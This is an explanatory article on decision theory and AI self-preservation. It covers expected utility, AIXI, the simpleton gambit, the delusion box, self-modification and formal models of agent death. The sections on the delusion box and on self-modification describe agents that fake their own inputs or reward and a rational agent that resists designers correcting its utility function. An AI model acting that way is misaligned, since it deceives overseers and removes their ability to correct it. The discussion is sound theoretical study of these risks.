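# Should an Uncertain Agent Avoid Destroying Its Own Capabilities or Existence?

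## Agents, uncertainty and what counts as self-destruction

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes. Some actions may end the agent, or leave it running but unable to do anything. Whether an agent that is unsure about the world should treat such an action as high-risk depends on what it is unsure of, what it stands to lose, and which of several technical senses of "high-risk" is meant.

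Suppose a maintenance robot has to clear a jammed valve in a pumping station. It can work the valve loose with a wrench, which takes three days. Or it can send a surge of current through the valve's motor, which would finish the job at once but burn out the robot's only processor. The surge will probably free the valve, but the robot is not sure. If the surge fails, the valve stays jammed and the robot cannot try anything else.

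### How an agent chooses

In the standard model, an agent acts, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds with an observation, and the agent acts again. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores the step, and the agent learns from these rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the record of past actions, observations and rewards a history, and define a policy as a rule that takes any history and returns an action. If the robot's history is two days of gauge readings and wrench turns, its policy returns either another turn of the wrench or the surge.

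To compare the two, the robot needs more than the instruction "clear the valve". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* explains why: an action that usually turns out well may sometimes turn out disastrously, so the designer has to specify how good and bad outcomes trade off. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

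EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Let a valve cleared today have utility 1 and one that stays jammed have utility 0. If the surge has a 0.8 probability of clearing the valve today, its expected utility is 0.8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave its best-known justification in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

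Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Suppose each day's delay multiplies the value of a cleared valve by 0.9 and the wrench is certain to work. Clearing the valve in three days is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the surge is the better choice at 0.8. The break-even probability, at which the surge is as good as declining it, is about 0.73.

This sum leaves out everything the robot might do afterwards. If another valve jams each time the robot clears one, and each takes three days, the wrench is worth 0.73 + 0.53 + 0.39 and so on, or about 2.69. The surge can never be worth more than 1, so no probability of success would justify it. But if the daily factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the wrench is worth only 0.14 and the surge is clearly better. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that for tasks without a fixed end, there is no uniquely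 right balance between near and distant rewards. Somebody has to choose a discounting scheme, and in this case that choice alone can determine whether the robot destroys itself.

Finally, the agent revises its probabilities in the light of evidence by Bayesian updating. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the robot's 0.8 came from two hypotheses. Either limescale has jammed the valve and the surge will free it (probability 0.8), or rust has jammed it and the surge will not (0.2). The robot taps the pipe and hears a dull sound, which limescale produces 30 per cent of the time and rust 90 per cent. The products are 0.24 and 0.18, so after rescaling, the probability of limescale, and therefore of the surge working, is 0.57. With only the one valve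 at stake, the robot should now use the wrench.

### AIXI

Someone had to give the robot its two hypotheses. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, instead starts with every environment that a computer program could produce. The longer the shortest program for an environment, the lower the prior weight AIXI gives it. In the version that Martin and colleagues use, the weight is 2 to the power of minus that length, so each additional bit halves it. AIXI updates these weights in the Bayesian way as observations arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all the weighted environments. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action's expected reward already includes any later reward that the agent is likely to gain from what it learns.

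Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all these environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful as a theoretical limit. If AIXI mishandles a self-destructive action, the cause cannot be a lack of intelligence.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, however, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the original AIXI as a dualist, meaning that it treats its policy as fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who can lose the game but whose brain is outside it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast such a player with an agent made of the same parts as the world around it. The maintenance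 robot is the second kind of agent, since its processor is part of the pumping station's equipment.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Anvil Problem*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI and a computable variant of it would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The entry also mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI may fix this in practice. Other researchers have changed the model itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, a condition they call mortality. In a later model by the same pair, the agent is only a string of bits on the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of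 intelligence. They prefer to enlarge AIXI's set of hypotheses until it can include agents like AIXI itself. The original AIXI is therefore a good guide to how the robot should reason about an unknown world, but not to how it should account for the fact that it can break.

### Four things the robot may be unsure of

The figure of 0.8 could come from different kinds of doubt. Maintenance records might show that a surge frees eight valves in ten, with luck determining which ones. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this aleatoric uncertainty, unpredictability that remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. In its example, a Tetris player who knows the program thoroughly still cannot predict the shape of the next piece.

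Doubt between limescale and rust is model uncertainty, often called "epistemic" in the technical literature, because the robot does not know which description of the world is true. If the robot must choose at once, expected utility treats model uncertainty and chance alike, so a probability of 0.8 counts the same either way. The difference matters when the robot can investigate first. Tapping the pipe was worth the trouble because it could help show whether the problem was limescale or rust, whereas investigating a lottery does not improve its odds. Real cases nearly always contain some model uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes that the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, and that treating a probability as known simplifies the problem. The truth may also be something nobody has listed, such as the surge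 setting fire to the pumping station.

The robot may also be uncertain about its sensor readings. If the gauge is stuck and the valve is already open, the surge would destroy the processor for nothing. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), the engineer Mykel Kochenderfer lists uncertainty about the present state of the world separately from uncertainty about how the world works. He also lists uncertainty about how others will respond, but for a robot alone in a pumping station, that is part of the uncertainty about how the world works.

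Kochenderfer's list takes the objective as given, but the robot may be unsure of its objective too. Its principal, the body on whose behalf it acts, told it to clear valves as fast as possible, but the robot may not know whether the principal meant even if that meant losing the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in the context for which the designer wrote it. If the designer had only wrenches in mind, the instruction is weak evidence about whether the robot should use a surge. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the idea a Bayesian form, in which the agent holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about the true one. Such a robot could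 be 99% sure that the surge would free the valve and still doubt that it should go ahead.

### Ending, damage, pausing and replacement

A self-destructive action is one after which the agent no longer exists or no longer acts. A capability-destroying action leaves the agent in existence but permanently removes some or all of its ability to sense, reason or act. The simpleton gambit is an offer of very high reward if the agent rewrites itself into a trivial program that always takes the same action. An agent that accepts still acts but can no longer choose what to do, so its loss of capability is close to self-destruction. Pausing an agent and replacing it look similar from outside, but the resulting losses can differ greatly.

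| Event | In the robot's case | When it is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | The surge destroys the processor and the memory on it | Only if somebody has a stored copy and a machine to run it on |
| Loss of a capability | The surge spares the processor but ruins the camera or the arm | If the robot or a technician can repair the part; the loss is then temporary, and the action was not capability-destroying |
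| Pause | The robot halts with its memory intact | As long as the memory lasts and a timer or a person restarts it |
| Replacement by a copy | The same program and memory run on another machine | Little needs reversing, apart from whatever happened since the last save |
| Replacement by a successor | A different program takes over the job | If the old program survives and whoever is then in control agrees to restore it |

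Reversibility comes in degrees. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) measures the irreversibility of a change by the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than unscrewing its lid. The least reversible changes end in terminal states, in which an agent's sensors, policy and actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) have all stopped working. A terminal state is the extreme case of a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover what was lost. Formal models represent terminal states in various ways, such as an end to all further observations.

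Christov-Moore and colleagues add that finality is relative to the agent. A technician might restore the burnt-out robot, but the robot can do nothing after the surge to make this happen. It can, however, prepare beforehand by saving a copy of its memory elsewhere and checking that somebody knows where the copy is.

Such preparation can be easy for software. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital over biological intelligence, including the ability to copy a system together with its accumulated experience and to halt and resume copies as needed. They also mention a speculative virtual world, from earlier work by Hutter, in which the loss from "death" may be negligible because a perfect backup exists. The maintenance robot has one processor and, so far, no backup. An agent in its position would also have to include doubt about whether a backup works in its model uncertainty.

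Whether a copy makes up for the loss of the original depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. If the robot's utility function counts only cleared valves, a second robot that clears them equally well replaces it completely. According to the *Anvil Problem* entry, an advanced AI might likewise build a new generation of itself with no regard for the destruction of the old, provided the new system served its goals better. Successors are riskier than copies in that the first agent may be unable to correct a successor that turns out to pursue something else. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that the first agent has all the power while it designs its successor, but the successor may then be far more intelligent.

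### Three meanings of "high-risk"

Economists often measure risk by how widely the possible outcomes spread. With one valve at stake, the surge yields 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. The wrench yields 0.73 for certain, so it has no spread. The surge is therefore riskier by this measure, but an agent that maximises expected utility still chooses it because its expected utility is higher. Other theories take spread into account. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a cautious agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible gain multiplied by a reduced probability of getting it. If the robot squares that probability, the surge is worth 0.64, which is less than 0.73, so it uses the wrench. But spread is an odd measure of self-destruction,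 because a surge that was certain to free the valve and burn out the processor would have no spread and would count as riskless.

Risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, this usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Under this definition, losing the processor counts directly toward the risk. If more valves are waiting, the surge is certain to forfeit later work worth 1.96. If no more valves are waiting, losing the processor doesn't reduce the robot's utility, and the only expected loss comes from the one-in-five chance that the valve stays jammed. The principal, who paid for the robot, may still count the processor as a loss.

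An action can also count as high-risk because a rule forbids it unless the evidence is strong. The same entry gives the example of a suspected defect in an aeroplane engine. Delaying a flight over a false alarm is a much smaller mistake than flying with a real defect, so the airline should delay the flight even if the evidence of a defect falls well short of scientific proof. The precautionary principle in international treaties applies similar reasoning to health and the environment. Such a rule might permit the surge if the 0.8 is based on a thousand recorded cases and forbid it if the 0.8 is a guess, although an expected-utility calculation would treat the two figures the same way. This is different from pessimism, which means giving bad outcomes more probability than the evidence warrants, because a robot following the rule can believe that the chance of success is 0.8 and still forgo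 the surge.

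## The simpleton gambit: giving up all future action for a promised reward

In the simpleton gambit, an agent earns a reward by giving up its capabilities, whereas the maintenance robot burns out its processor as a side effect of clearing the valve. Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the gambit in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* with a story about a famous scientist whom the listener trusts completely. The scientist offers an operation that would bring permanent happiness, complete knowledge or immortality, but would leave the listener as intelligent as a stone. There is also a small chance that it will go wrong. Orseau and Ring then put the same offer to a series of artificial agents modelled on AIXI. The paper and its companion, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, appear in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson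 and Looks (2011).

The offer makes sense only if the world can read the agent's program. Suppose the owner of the pumping station scores the robot by looking at the valves. The robot can then earn whatever a program that only stands still would earn, just by standing still, so it has no reason to change its program. Orseau and Ring therefore argue that an agent whose program nobody else can read may never need to rewrite it. But suppose the owner's software scans the robot's memory every evening and gives the top score whenever the program consists of a single instruction to stand still. Standing still is then not enough, and the robot has to replace its own program with that instruction to get the score.

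In the formal model, each action therefore consists of an ordinary action and the program that will choose the next action. The environment can read both, but it cannot rewrite the program. The simpleton always takes action 0 and keeps itself as the next program.

### How five agents respond

Orseau and Ring consider four agents that get utility from different things, and add a fifth that cares only about staying as it is. The offer has to take a different form for each agent.

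| Agent | What gives it utility | What the world offers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 at each step | Reward 1 at every step for a simpleton | Accepts if the offer is probable enough |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal once, the sooner the better | A goal that only a simpleton can reach | Accepts, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Easily predictable observations for a simpleton, very complex ones otherwise | Unclear |
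| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Very complex observations for a simpleton, simple ones otherwise | Accepts |
| Survival | Keeping its original program | Nothing it could value | Refuses |

A reinforcement-learning agent that already knew the true environment would accept the offer if it was genuine and refuse it if it was a trick. An agent that is still learning accepts once it considers the offer likely enough to be genuine. If it was deceived, it can only take action 0 from then on and may never receive any reward again. But an agent that always refuses does worse than it could have in environments where the offer is genuine. Orseau and Ring conclude that no learning agent can be optimal in every environment.

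The goal-seeking agent first tries its ordinary actions, and none of them reaches the goal. Each failure rules out some environments in which ordinary actions would have worked, so the environments in which only a simpleton succeeds gain weight. The agent accepts the gambit once these environments hold more than half of the total weight. The claim is limited to "some goals" because other goals may have no environment in which becoming a simpleton is the only way to reach them.

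Orseau and Ring leave open whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept. It would have to understand its environment well to recognise the offer, and by then it might be predicting well enough without accepting. An agent of this type makes only a limited number of mistakes before its predictions become as good as possible, so accepting would improve them little. But a version of the agent that knew the environment's program, and still had to predict with its ordinary learning method, would accept at once.

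A knowledge-seeking agent eventually agrees to become a simpleton because of how the model defines knowledge. The agent's utility rises as observations contradict more of the environments it once thought possible, even if nothing remains that could reason about the result. After a long time without accepting, the agent has learned nearly everything it can from the simple observations. It then predicts that only self-modification will give it more knowledge, so it accepts.

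The survival agent gets utility 1 at each step on which its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise. Offering it the gambit would be contradictory, because the offer would have to promise maximum utility to an agent whose utility drops to 0 once it accepts.

Orseau and Ring call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", since full proofs would need much more formalism. They also found a flaw in the usual test of a learning agent, which compares the learner's choices with those of an agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent shares that history and so becomes a simpleton too. The two then agree on every later action, and the learner passes the test. Orseau and Ring found no standard free of problems and settled on an informal one, under which an agent that modifies itself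 is held responsible for all the later mistakes that an unmodified agent would have avoided.

### The break-even probability

How probable does the offer have to be? Let C be the expected utility of declining, G the utility of accepting a genuine offer, and L the utility of accepting a false one. If the offer is genuine with probability p, accepting has an expected utility of pG + (1 − p)L. The agent should accept when this is greater than C:

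pG + (1 − p)L > C

p(G − L) > C − L

p > (C − L)/(G − L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as a genuine offer is better than declining and a false one is worse. Suppose declining is worth 60 and accepting a false offer is worth nothing:

| Value of a genuine offer (G) | Advantage over declining | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 0.30 |
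| 100 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 65 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 61 | 1 | 0.98 |

At G = 65 the agent risks 60 to gain 5, so it needs odds better than 12 to 1. An agent that is already doing well should therefore be close to certain before it gives up all future action for a slightly better deal. This follows from ordinary expected utility, without any special fear of self-destruction or pessimism about the odds, because an agent that accepts by mistake loses everything it would otherwise have gone on to earn.

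LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* likewise notes that an agent that wrongly believes it is facing the gambit ends up with a very low payoff, L, because it can no longer act. But L need not be zero. If a robot standing still is worth 20, perhaps because it props open a door, the break-even probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 for G = 100, and from 0.92 to 0.89 for G = 65. If standing still does damage, so that L = −40, the break-even probability for G = 100 rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

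C includes the value of everything the agent might do after declining, such as checking whether the offer is real and accepting it later, just as the wrench's value includes its future use when more valves are waiting. The formula shows how high p must be for the agent to accept, but not how the agent should estimate p.

Under this formula, the decision also depends on whether utility has an upper limit. In Orseau and Ring's model the reward at any step cannot exceed 1, so an agent that already averages 0.9 should accept even the best possible offer only if the probability that it is genuine is above 0.9, assuming a false offer is worth nothing. Without a limit, whoever makes the offer can overcome any doubt by promising more. If the probability is one in a thousand, an agent with C = 60 and L = 0 should accept any promise above 60,000.

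Orseau and Ring derive a stricter condition for their reinforcement-learning agent. Write r̄ for the average reward the agent would get by declining if the offer is genuine. They show that the agent accepts whenever p > 1/(2 − r̄). For r̄ = 0.6 this is about 0.71, where the formula above gives 0.60. The gap comes from what each calculation assumes about declining a false offer. With a single value C, declining is worth the same whether the offer is genuine or false. Orseau and Ring allow for the possibility that, if the offer is false, declining would earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step. A general version keeps the two cases apart. If declining is worth C₁ when the offer is genuine and C₀ when it is false, the agent should accept when

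p > (C₀ − L)/[(C₀ − L) + (G − C₁)]

Setting C₀ = 1, C₁ = r̄, G = 1 and L = 0 gives Orseau and Ring's condition. The goal-seeking agent never reaches its goal if it declines a genuine offer, so for that agent C₁ = 0 and the threshold is one half. Orseau and Ring's condition is sufficient for acceptance but not necessary, so an agent that assigns a probability between 0.60 and 0.71 to the offer being genuine may accept or refuse, depending on what it expects to earn if the offer is false.

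These numbers are all from the agent's point of view. Suppose the nightly scan that rewards a one-line program is a fault in the scoring software, and the owner wanted clear valves all along. The robot gets its 100 if the fault is real, but either way the owner gets a motionless robot and a station full of jammed valves, so accepting is a loss for the owner at every value of p. A correct expected-utility calculation keeps the robot from giving up too much for too little reward, but it doesn't ensure that the reward measures anything worth having.

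### The delusion box

In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau examine this weakness by adding a device called the delusion box, which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. The box represents any shortcut by which an agent might tamper with its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

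The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. The calculation and the threshold have the same form as for the gambit. The agent uses the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner.

The goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If the maintenance robot's goal is a gauge reading of "open", it can have the box display that reading and leave the valve alone. This agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so it needs very little confidence when the fake route is much quicker. If faking success takes three fewer steps than real success, a probability of one in eight is enough. The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, but to replace a complicated world with a sequence it can predict without error.

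The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box, because it already knows whatever it would program the box to show. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot satisfy by faking its inputs. He also described a version of the goal that would fail, in which the agent's only aim is to be able to predict every possible future. Such an agent might jump into a trap where all observations are the same whatever it does, because it would then predict perfectly. He said that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a move.

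Orseau acknowledged a different flaw in the 2011 agent, which works only in deterministic environments. Where there is randomness, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He was then finishing a new version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, meant to fix this. Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to general intelligence in the real world, but this recommendation needs the same caution. The agent resists the delusion box, but by the argument in the other paper, it accepts the simpleton gambit whenever becoming a simpleton would give it more to observe.

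Using the box is less drastic than accepting the gambit, because the agent can still reason and act. It does lose contact with the world, to a degree that depends on the type of agent. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which leaves them blind. If this blindness is permanent, using the box destroys a capability, although the agent could in principle reset the box at any time.

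### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing threatens an agent that uses the box. Ring and Orseau next make the agent mortal by letting the environment rewrite its program, so the agent can lose its capabilities without agreeing to it.

Ring and Orseau argue that the survival agent, which can now lose its program, will stop exploring altogether in some environments (Statement 5). In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and restores it on the next. Once the agent thinks it sufficiently likely that it is in this environment, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful for survival, the agent will not find out.

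Nothing irreversible happens in this example, and each deletion loses the agent only one step of utility. But an agent that tries to avoid every interruption can permanently cut itself off from information it needs, including information about how to survive. Ring and Orseau describe the result as a simplistic class of behaviour from which the agent never escapes, which is close to the simpleton it was trying not to become.

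Their next result concerns the reinforcement-learning agent. In a special case, they argue, the optimal version of this agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent (Statement 6). The case depends on two assumptions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton, and the simpleton always sets the delusion box to output 0.
- The true reward also appears in the part of the observation that the agent leaves alone, so the agent loses no information by having the box show a reward of 1.

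"Optimal" also means that the agent knows its environment and has nothing to learn. Such an agent uses the box to collect a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact. If the program changes, the reward drops to 0, so its reward is the same as the survival agent's utility at every step.

The same type of agent thus accepts the loss of its capabilities in one paper and guards against it in the other. The break-even formula explains why. In the gambit, the simpleton gets the maximum reward and the unmodified agent gets something less. With the delusion box, the unmodified agent already gets the maximum and the simpleton gets nothing. C is then as high as G could ever be, so the break-even probability rises to 1 and no offer can make the agent better off. Whether a reward-seeking agent protects itself therefore depends on which program the environment rewards, not on any preference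 for survival as such.

Ring and Orseau think that the result has a more general meaning and that a learning agent should come to behave the same way, but they argue only for the special case. The result would fail if the agent could set the box to keep showing a reward of 1 after the agent's program had changed, because the agent would then have no reason to avoid the change.

The other agents face compromises. A goal-seeking agent that fakes its observations cannot see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it might pursue its real goal, if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between learning about threats, which means making prediction errors, and predicting perfectly until something rewrites it.

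The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but survival is not its only goal (Statement 7). It must stay intelligent to keep making discoveries, but intelligence alone does not produce them. This argument assumes that an agent receives only predictable observations once its program has changed, whereas the gambit offers a knowledge-seeker the opposite.

### When self-modification is harmless

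The gambit is an extreme self-modification. Most changes an agent could make to itself would be smaller, and some would be improvements, such as a faster way of doing the same calculation. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that can change itself in any way at any time will avoid damaging changes. As in Orseau and Ring's model, every action includes a choice of what the agent will be next, in this case its next policy or utility function.

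They compare three ways of evaluating a plan. In one, a "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it does best by adopting a function that gives everything the top score. In their example, a chess-playing agent communicates through a text interface with a bug that lets it submit a command resetting its utility function to a constant 1. After that, the agent has no reason to play well. At worst it cares only about surviving to keep getting the top score, and in milder cases it may be indifferent to being shut down.

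An "ignorant" agent keeps its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent between preserving its policy and damaging it, because it doesn't account for the damage when it plans. The maintenance robot would be ignorant if it planned to burn out its processor today and clear another valve tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Dualist agents, such as the original AIXI, are typically ignorant.

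A "realistic" agent also judges outcomes by its present utility function, but it predicts what its future self would actually do. The chess player would refuse to change its utility function to the constant 1, since a version of itself content with every position would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may still modify itself, but every policy it changes to along the way also acts optimally by the original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

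This theorem is compatible with the gambit, although the two seem to conflict. Everitt and colleagues class the way Orseau and Ring's agents evaluate plans as equivalent to the realistic one, yet most of those agents agree to become simpletons. The theorem also requires what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility nor the observations it expects may depend on its changes to itself, except through the actions that follow from them. The owner who scans the robot's program and rewards a short one breaks this condition. Good judgement about self-modification therefore protects an agent from damaging itself pointlessly, but not from damaging itself for a reward.

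"Harmless" in the theorem also means only harmless by the agent's original utility function and beliefs, so the theorem gives no protection if either is badly wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring if its designers have made it explore more than its own expected utility would justify. The theorem doesn't rule out the delusion box either, because an agent can tamper with the observations that feed into its utility function without changing the function itself. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later work by Everitt and others identifies design conditions that remove the incentive for this sort of tampering, one of which is that the agent optimises its current reward function.

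### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem requires perfect optimisation, which no real agent achieves. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the assumption of modification independence and examine the worst case to see whether an almost perfect agent is also almost safe. They find that it depends on where the agent's imperfection lies.

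Suppose first that the agent always picks the best action according to its beliefs, but those beliefs are slightly wrong. Let γ be the discount factor. If utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the agent can collect a discounted total of at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. An error of at most ε in the utility function then lowers that total by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01. An error of the same size in the agent's probabilities at each step can lower it more, because errors about successive steps add up. The bound on that loss is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65.

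Neither figure grows over time, and self-modification does not make either worse. The agent keeps doing what is best according to its slightly mistaken judgment, and it never becomes something it would consider inferior. Tětek and colleagues find the same for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

An agent with accurate knowledge that sometimes chooses a slightly inferior plan is in more danger. Suppose its plan at step 1 has a discounted utility within ε of the best plan's. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ when evaluated at step 1, so the agent could lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, measured at that step. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent starts within 1 per cent of the best possible result, but it could be losing about a tenth of everything still available by step 23 and all of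 it by step 45.

To show that the bound is close to the truth, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of it. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 at each step and the other worth 0. Each policy passes control to the next, and all of them take the good action until a certain step and the worthless one forever after. With the numbers above, they switch at step 45. Like the simpleton, the agent gives up everything, but only from that step onwards and without any promised reward. It does so because the loss, seen from the first step, is worth less than 0.1. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

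Tětek and colleagues derive a worst case, for an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects along the way. They do not claim that every imperfect agent will end up like this. An agent that could hold its later versions to the standard of the first would avoid the decline, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to do so. They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about its errors.

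## How an agent represents and values its own end

The break-even formula includes L, the utility of accepting a false offer, which is zero in most of the examples above. When the action ends the agent, L is the utility of no longer existing. The agent can never observe it, and the designer may never have chosen a value for it. Yet whether the agent avoids its own end or pursues it can depend on how L compares with the agent's other utilities.

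### Two formal pictures of death

Martin and colleagues found a value for death in the mathematics of AIXI. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop printing observations and rewards at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation may sum to less than one. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

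loss = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations)

Suppose the maintenance robot's gauge has only two possible readings, and the robot assigns probability 0.5 to "open" and 0.3 to "jammed". These sum to 0.8, so the loss is 0.2. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the probability that the robot dies at that step, because if no observation arrives, the policy has no input and the robot never acts again.

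Death can also be modeled as an absorbing state of the world, in which the agent receives the same observation and the same reward at every later step, whatever it does. The reward affects the agent's earlier choices because it determines how bad it is to enter that state, while the observation has no effect on them.

Martin and colleagues prove that representing death as missing probability is equivalent to representing it as a death-state with zero reward (Theorem 5). They take an environment with missing probability and assign that probability to a special death observation, so that the probabilities sum to one. The death observation has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it appears, so it adds nothing to the expected reward. Histories without it contribute what they did before, because their probabilities and rewards haven't changed. Every policy therefore has the same expected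 reward in both environments, and an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same way in both.

For example, suppose the robot has a 0.2 chance of dying at each step, a reward of 0.6 for each step it survives and a discount factor of 0.9. In both pictures, its expected total V satisfies V = 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.9V), which gives about 1.71. If the death-state gave a reward of 0.5 per step instead of zero, the total would be about 5.29 and the two pictures would no longer be equivalent.

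An agent can therefore act on a value for death that appears nowhere in its program. AIXI, for example, behaves as if its definition set that value to zero. Martin and colleagues caution that the agents they study are incomputable and that agents people build may behave differently.

### Why lowering every reward can reverse the decision

Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on the agent's other options. Martin and colleagues show this for an agent that already knows its true environment. An action that brings certain death gives every later observation zero probability, so its value is exactly zero. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero. If rewards are never negative, that value must be positive, so the agent will not take the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so zero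 is the best value available and the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one (Theorem 8).

A designer can move an agent from one case to the other by subtracting the same amount from every reward. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step, and the designer lowers all rewards by 1:

| Rewards | Each step alive | Each step dead | Total if it continues | Total if it ends | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
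| Original | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Continue |
| Lowered by 1, death as missing probability | −0.4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | End |
| Lowered by 1, with an explicit death-state lowered too | −0.4 | −1 | −4 | −10 | Continue |

The totals use a discount factor of 0.9. Lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change how plans rank, because it reduces every plan's total equally, in this case by 10. But when death is represented only as missing probability, a plan that ends in death avoids this reduction, since a dead agent has no rewards to lower. The last row corrects this by including death as a state in the model and lowering its reward with the others.

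The two theorems cover only certain, immediate death and rewards that all have the same sign. When gains and losses mix, whether the agent does better to survive depends on the sign of its discounted total reward, because death counts as zero. Suppose a robot must spend two days digging out mud, at −1 a day, before it can earn 1 every day after that. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the total is 6.2, so the robot carries on. For a less patient robot with a factor of 0.5, the total is −1, and it would do better to burn out its processor before it starts digging.

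AIXI does not know its environment and can only estimate its chance of dying, which it tends to rate lower the longer it survives. It also assigns death a value of zero, so the choice of reward range matters for AIXI too. Martin and colleagues describe that range as a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

### Missing probability as ignorance

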